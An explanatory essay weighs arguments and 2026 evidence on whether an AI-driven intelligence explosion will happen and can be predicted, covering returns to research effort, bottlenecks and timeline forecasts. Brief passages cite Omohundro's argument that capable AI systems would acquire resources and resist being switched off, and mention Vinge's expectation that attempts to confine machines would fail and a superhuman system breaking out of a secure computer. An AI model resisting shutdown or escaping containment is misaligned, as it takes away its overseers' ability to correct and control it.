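The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence depends on its environment. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days and pointed out that children who grow up without human culture never develop normal human abilities. He also cited the no-free-lunch theorems and concluded that "the intelligence of a human is specialized in the problem of being human".

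Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* that some specialists are far less narrow than others. Humans, unlike octopuses, can work on the Moon, though none of their ancestors lived there. He also compares ways of predicting a biased coin. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession starts at 50% and adjusts with each toss, so after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives heads about a 67% chance. It soon does nearly as well as the first rule on the 73% coin, and much better on most others. A person can also notice that heads and tails alternate, a pattern Laplace's rule can't detect. This answers the no-free-lunch argument because the real world contains patterns.

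Yudkowsky's reply about culture is less convincing. He points out that the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself in three days to play Go far better than any person, without learning from human games. But a computer can simulate everything that matters in Go, because the rules are the whole environment, and it can't simulate a patient's liver nearly as well. Chollet is therefore right that a machine needs surroundings to learn from, and this could greatly slow its learning in subjects where the surroundings respond slowly.

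The computer scientist Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017), distinguishes the ability to do a task from the ability to get better at it. A program that translates well may be no use at improving translation programs. This is a good objection to assuming the proportionality thesis, but it doesn't show that the thesis is false. It is also a reason to measure how good machines are at AI research, which companies now train them to do.

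### How fast research gets harder

In 2014 the writer and technologist Ramez Naam pointed out that companies such as Intel are already far more capable than any individual and design better computers, yet have not caused an intelligence explosion. He also calculated that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

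The 70% seems to come from dividing √2 by 2. That assumes a team with an intelligence of 1 can design only a mind of 1, but in the example the team has designed a mind of 2. Under Naam's assumption, that mind could then design one of about 2.8, which could design one of about 3.4, and so on. Progress would still stall, but at 4, or four times the intelligence of the whole team. This result depends heavily on the assumption about the square, which is only an illustration.

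In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern Branwen replies to arguments like Naam's. He argues that a hard problem is hard for everyone, so machines need only be better at it than their rivals, and a small advantage can be decisive. For example, a player with a 55% chance of winning each round will win a 401-round match about 98% of the time. Machines can also settle for approximate answers or switch to an easier problem. Branwen is right that slow progress could still leave people far behind, but this doesn't show that progress would accelerate.

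In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022; journal version 2024), Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion would require scientifically implausible growth. Part of his evidence is about hardware. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. The summary also cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

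How much linear gains in performance would limit an intelligence explosion depends on the scale used to measure performance. On the usual rating scale for chess players, every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. In weather forecasting, the gains really are linear, because chaos means that each extra day of forecast requires multiplying precision by the same factor. Thorstad's evidence shows that improving performance through hardware alone takes large increases in computing power, but a machine that designs its successors could also improve their software.

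He also relies on "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems. Over the four decades they studied, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of effort yielded about five doublings of density. If chips had done the research themselves, and each doubling of density had doubled the workforce, the workforce would have grown fast enough for progress to accelerate. Instead, people did the research, and their numbers grew too slowly for that.

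Researchers call this ratio the returns to research effort, or r. Suppose that AI systems do all AI research, that the number a company can run grows in proportion to the efficiency of their software, and that doubling their number doubles the speed of progress on equally hard problems. If r is 0.8, each doubling of efficiency takes 19% longer than the last. If r is 1.2, each takes 11% less time, and if r is 1.9, 28% less.

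Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this test to AI software in 2025 and concluded that r could well be above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite later central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that, at such values, the pace of AI progress would reach ten times today's within about 18 months of full automation. They stress that the data are limited and that their calculation assumes no other bottleneck. The estimates may also be too high if some of the progress attributed to researchers came from bigger computers. Still, Bloom's findings are compatible with an intelligence explosion, which considerably weakens one of Thorstad's main arguments.

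### The feedback loop in 2026

AI companies now use their own systems for much of their research. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They report that AI systems wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. By August 2026 AI was doing 26% of the company's research and development under only general human direction, up from 1% in March. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings behind the research and development figures.

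Neither figure measures how much faster the research goes. A company could hand over the easiest quarter of its work to AI and hardly speed up. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report that accompanies the model, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues also mention that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

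Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate whether the loop is strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more people or computers. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. By their estimate, tripling the efficiency of AI software adds about seven points. They assume that r is 1, so to sustain the acceleration, those seven points have to roughly triple the productivity of research, or raise it by about 15% a point.

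Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when coding agents appeared and the benefit was roughly zero, so a fourfold gain comes to about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. They think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and labour is only part of what research needs. But they also think each point is becoming more valuable, so an average since 2025 may understate the value of the latest points.

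The result also depends on r. If r is 1.2, the threshold falls from 15% to about 13%, and if it is 1.9, to about 8%, slightly below the estimated 9%. The gap between 15% and 9% is therefore not very reliable, though this is not good evidence that an explosion has begun, since 9% is probably too high. Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that several bottlenecks could make an acceleration fizzle out. They did not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues likewise think productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

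METR has also tested AI systems on a research task. Volunteers had made a small language model train 33 times faster through 82 improvements. By METR's very rough estimate, each further 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work, and most of that time went on ideas that failed. The Decoder reports that six AI models started from a recent, highly optimised version and made only small contributions, with budgets of up to $10,000, enough to pay people for about four percentage points of improvement. The test was deliberately hard, because the easy improvements had already been made, and newer models might do better. Still, it bears more directly on whether AI can speed up AI research than the share of code that AI writes.

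Measuring one company at a time could miss an acceleration. Burtsev shows that companies can set one off together even if none could do so alone. Suppose that an improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.6 times as much further improvement there and 0.5 times as much at the other, which copies it. Alone, each company's improvements would shrink every round because 0.6 is below 1, but the total across both companies is 1.1, so each round of improvement is larger than the last. Secrecy between companies would weaken this effect.

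An acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues expect one in tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, before any broader acceleration. A system could become much better at making AI software efficient without becoming better at running a school, where nobody can score the results quickly and reliably. This is an example of Chalmers's correlation obstacle. The narrow ability could still help find a more general learning method, so the obstacle may only delay a broader explosion.

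### Experiments, chips and materials

Suppose a tenth of the time in a research project is spent on steps that machines can't speed up. Even if machines did all the other steps instantly, the project would go at most ten times faster. For it to go a hundred times faster, the steps they can't speed up could take at most a hundredth of the time. Some parts of AI research can also be improved only so far. Cunningham and colleagues note that if code uses a chip at 50% efficiency, better programming can at most double its speed.

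Experiments on AI systems need a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on the final training of its models. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting to use them. They could choose their experiments better than people do, but nobody knows how much that would make up for the shortage.

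According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do. Results from small experiments sometimes don't hold for large models, but researchers can already predict some large-model results from very small experiments. This is probably the most important unsettled question about a software explosion, and AI companies have most of the data that could help answer it.

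Training a leading model can also take three months or more. If every generation needed a full training run, this would set the kind of minimum generation time Ord describes. Companies can partly avoid this limit by improving a model they have already trained, or by making training more efficient so that the next model needs less.

New chips take longer because they depend on factories and power stations that take years to build. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Greater intelligence might help a company design a better data centre, but the company would still need planning permission.

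Outside computing, the delays are often even longer. Chan and colleagues point out that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments take time and new products may need supply chains for specialised materials. A trial that compares patients' survival after five years takes at least five years. An engineer can heat an alloy to find out sooner how it will corrode over a decade, but she first has to know how heat changes the corrosion.

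Better theories and simulations can replace some experiments, as they have in much of aircraft design, and more laboratories can run others in parallel. So these are mostly bounded limits, and they apply unevenly. They would slow a machine developing a drug much more than one looking for weaknesses in computer code. An explosion that needed only software could also finish before anyone finished building the next chip factory.

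## Whether the course of an intelligence explosion can be predicted

Like any other prediction, the claim that an intelligence explosion will not happen needs evidence, such as a chip shortage that nobody can fix in time. A person can accept the separate claim that nobody can foresee what an explosion would bring and still expect one next year. Similarly, someone who smells gas and sees someone strike a match can predict a blast without knowing what damage it will do.

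### Popper on the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued against what he called historicism, the view that social scientists can discover where history is heading. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which naimisha_forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, he claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". The core of the argument has three steps:

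1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper supported the second step by arguing that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow, because then they would have discovered it today. He also argued that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. This second argument is close to Wolpert's theorem about devices inside the universe they predict.

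This rules out stating the content of a discovery before anyone makes it, but not predicting when it will come, how fast a field will move or what the work will cost. A company starting a five-year drug trial knows roughly when it will find out whether the drug works and how much the trial will cost, but not the result. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for ten years. He was roughly right, although he could not have described all the inventions that made this growth possible.

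Forecasts like Moore's work best when progress comes from many small steps, because the surprises may average out, as they do when a large sample of atoms decays. If progress depends on a single new idea, even its date is hard to guess. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the hope of getting power from atoms "moonshine", and within weeks Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Popper's argument therefore matters more if an intelligence explosion needs a new idea than if improvements to today's methods are enough.

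Popper also argued that historical trends can't be tested on new cases, as scientific laws are, because there is only one human history. In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, he says that watching one caterpillar, however carefully, will not help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly. This is a fair warning to people who extend a curve of AI progress past the point where machines take over the research, because nobody has seen that happen. Up to that point, forecasters can learn from other cases, including computer chips, chess programs and several generations of language models.

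Neither argument supports someone who is sure that no explosion will come. Their claim is also a prediction about the growth of knowledge, so nobody could justify it if Popper's conclusion held without exception.

### Vinge's wall

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) expected people to create greater-than-human intelligence, and thought prediction would fail from then on because "our models must be discarded". He reported that science-fiction writers, who try to imagine the future in detail, already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

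He was fairly confident about the period leading up to the event. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and he expected automation to replace increasingly high-level jobs as it approached. He also said that if he was wrong, improvements in computer hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

Vinge did make some predictions about what lies beyond the wall. He expected progress to become much faster, attempts to confine the machines to fail, and the new minds to exchange thoughts over very fast connections. He also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a humanlike mind running at high speed, from "strong superhumanity", a different and better kind of mind. He suggested that a dog's mind would not arrive at human insights even after the equivalent of a thousand years of thinking. The wall is more plausible for strong superhumanity, because weak superhumanity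 would be like giving a team of good engineers an extra century, and people have some idea of what such a team could do.

The best argument that the course of an intelligence explosion can't be predicted is that anyone who could work out exactly what a smarter mind would do could do the same thing, and so would be just as smart.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky accepts that argument but thinks people can still predict a good deal. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he says he is too weak at chess to tell the former world champion Garry Kasparov from an ordinary grandmaster by their moves. His guesses about the next move would be the same for both, yet he expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, if a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict the turns.

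By the usual formula, a chess program rated 800 points above its opponent should score about 99% of the available points. A spectator who could guess each of its moves correctly half the time would have about one chance in a trillion of guessing 40 in a row. Kasparov said on Conversations with Tyler (*Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*) that the best players no longer play against machines "because you know the outcome".

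Yudkowsky also imagines a chess computer that chooses its moves at random, with exactly the probabilities he would give to Kasparov's. He would be as unsure of its next move as of Kasparov's, but he would expect to beat it easily, because a surprising move from the computer is probably a blunder, while one from Kasparov probably has a point that Yudkowsky missed.

The method works because everyone knows that Kasparov is good at chess, that he wants to win, and which moves the rules allow. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do, but does know that it won't knock over the board. Outside chess, nobody has a complete list of the possible actions. Someone trying to predict how a superhuman system might make money or break out of a secure computer has to allow for methods that depend on undiscovered facts,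 which is Popper's problem again.

Uncertainty about goals is probably more serious. Companies can't reliably tell from a trained network what it will pursue in a situation unlike its training. A passenger who doesn't know where her driver wants to go can still predict that he will probably get there, and that he will stop for petrol if the tank is nearly empty. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that capable AI systems with very different goals would likewise tend to acquire resources and resist being switched off. That tendency is plausible, but we couldn't predict from it what the systems would do with the resources.

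Knowing the players' goals is not enough to predict the outcome if several equally strong players have conflicting ones. A spectator watching two top chess programs knows that both are trying to win but can't say which will. An intelligence explosion involving rival companies and governments might be unpredictable for the same reason.

Universal limits make the course of an intelligence explosion a little easier to predict. If current physics is right, machines will not send a signal faster than light, however intelligent they become.

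The explosion itself is easier to predict than its aftermath in one respect, because AI companies have a fairly clear goal. They want more capable systems, and they measure progress with tests. It is therefore reasonable to expect more capable systems without knowing when they will arrive, just as a spectator can be sure that the stronger chess program will win without knowing whether it will take 30 moves or 90.

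### The 2026 forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, revised its forecasts in August 2026. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI system so good that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The group's simplest model uses "uplift", meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, put uplift at 2 and thought it would have to reach 20 for an Automated Coder. He estimated that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Going from 1 to 19 would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

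The group also made forecasts from company revenue and from the length of the tasks AI can complete, and all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views.

In November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts much earlier. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would exist before 2029. They all now think one will probably arrive in 2027.

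The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May, the institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

| Source | Milestone | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August | Automated Coder | Progress goes as fast as is technically feasible | About May 2028, on Kokotajlo's inputs to the simple model |
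| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May | Artificial general intelligence (AGI): beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Most panellists agree before 2100 that it exists, which the median expert thinks 80% likely | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |

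The definitions do not explain the gap between the forecasts. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to beat top experts within a few years, while the panel expects even AI that beats very good professionals to take decades. The panel does require AI to be commercially available and affordable, but that requirement is unlikely to account for a twenty-year difference. A footnote in the institute's summary defines AGI differently, as AI that outperforms the best humans.

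The forecasts' different conditions might explain more of the gap. The panellists gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 if it comes before 2100, so their overall chance for 2039 is roughly 20%. Suppose one of them agreed that, without a slowdown, AI had an even chance of beating top experts before 2028. To still give 20% for 2039, she would need to see at least a 60% chance that people would deliberately slow AI down and that no AGI would then arrive before 2040. The survey does not show whether any panellist thinks that. The panellists also answered six months before METR's report, and some may have changed their minds since.

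### Missing data

Forecasters don't know how much AI speeds up research today. Kokotajlo chose an uplift of 2 in August after weighing two sources. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, and in a survey of Anthropic's employees the estimates averaged 4. The new METR report estimates how much faster a whole company progresses, which is a different quantity, and its range is 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

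Outsiders cannot check that estimate properly. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said that Anthropic's redactions removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and said that publishing the details could help other developers go faster.

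This matters because the result was unexpected. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of at least 1.7, and even their most aggressive August model gave less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. Suppose the chance was 4%, and METR would detect a real speed-up of that size 80% of the time. If METR would also report one 10% of the time when none had occurred, its report raises the probability only to 25%. If that error rate is 1%, the probability rises to 77%. People who cannot see the evidence have to guess which error rate is closer to the truth.

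More data should usually narrow the range of forecasts, though members of the AI Futures Project have noted that it can also widen the range, especially if progress is slower than expected. Until Anthropic releases more data, outsiders don't have enough public evidence to be very confident in either direction.

### Disputed models

Missing data about the present cannot explain most of the gap between 2027 and 2050. If uplift in August was only 1.04, the lowest figure Kokotajlo considered, his simple model still predicts an Automated Coder by about spring 2030. If the doubling time is also twelve months instead of five, the predicted date is around 2035. A forecaster who expects 2050 has to either reject the model or think that a machine that can replace programmers will take many more years to match professionals in every other office job.

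METR (2025) noted that experts disagree considerably even about what measurements of AI's research abilities imply. A single team's models can also disagree. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher, based on much the same evidence, range from February 2027 with their full model to mid-2028 when they simply extrapolate employees' reports of their own productivity.

Past forecasts offer some help in choosing between models. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, but OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes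 proof in September 2026. The institute's panel also expected AI to manage software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. METR published a result of three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

These errors count against the panel's model, but not as heavily as their number suggests. Many have the same cause, forecasters' doubt that the 2024 speedup in AI progress would last. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. The panel's definition of AGI covers every office occupation, so success in mathematics and programming is only partial evidence about when AGI will arrive.

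The AI Futures Project also has a mixed record. In February it estimated that AI was progressing at about two-thirds of the speed in *AI 2027*, and Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that it then expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. By August it had raised its estimate to 70–90% of the scenario's speed, and in November it concluded that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. The group deserves credit for publishing these changes, but a forecast that moves by years within nine months could easily move again. That is a reason for people confident of 2027 to be less sure, as the panel's misses are for people confident that nothing will happen for decades.

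### What nobody could know in advance

Some of the uncertainty would remain even if everyone had Anthropic's data and agreed on a model. An explosion may depend on an idea nobody has had, or on decisions that politicians and company directors have not yet made. Nobody can say how many years of the spread these unknowns account for, partly because the AI Futures Project's forecasts exclude deliberate slowdowns. A forecaster who wants to predict what will actually happen has to include them, and should usually be less confident as a result.

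The details of an intelligence explosion are less predictable than its date. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but that a detailed one can be worth making even if it is unlikely. A scenario with 20 independent details, each 80% likely, has about a 1% chance of being entirely right. A wrong detail or a few correct ones therefore give only weak evidence about the rest of the forecast.

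Forecasts can also change what they predict, as when drivers avoid a bridge because they expect traffic. Lifland and colleagues call for an urgent pause or slowdown in AI development because they expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If governments and companies took that advice, such a system would probably not arrive in 2027, and nobody would find out whether the forecast would have been right without the slowdown.
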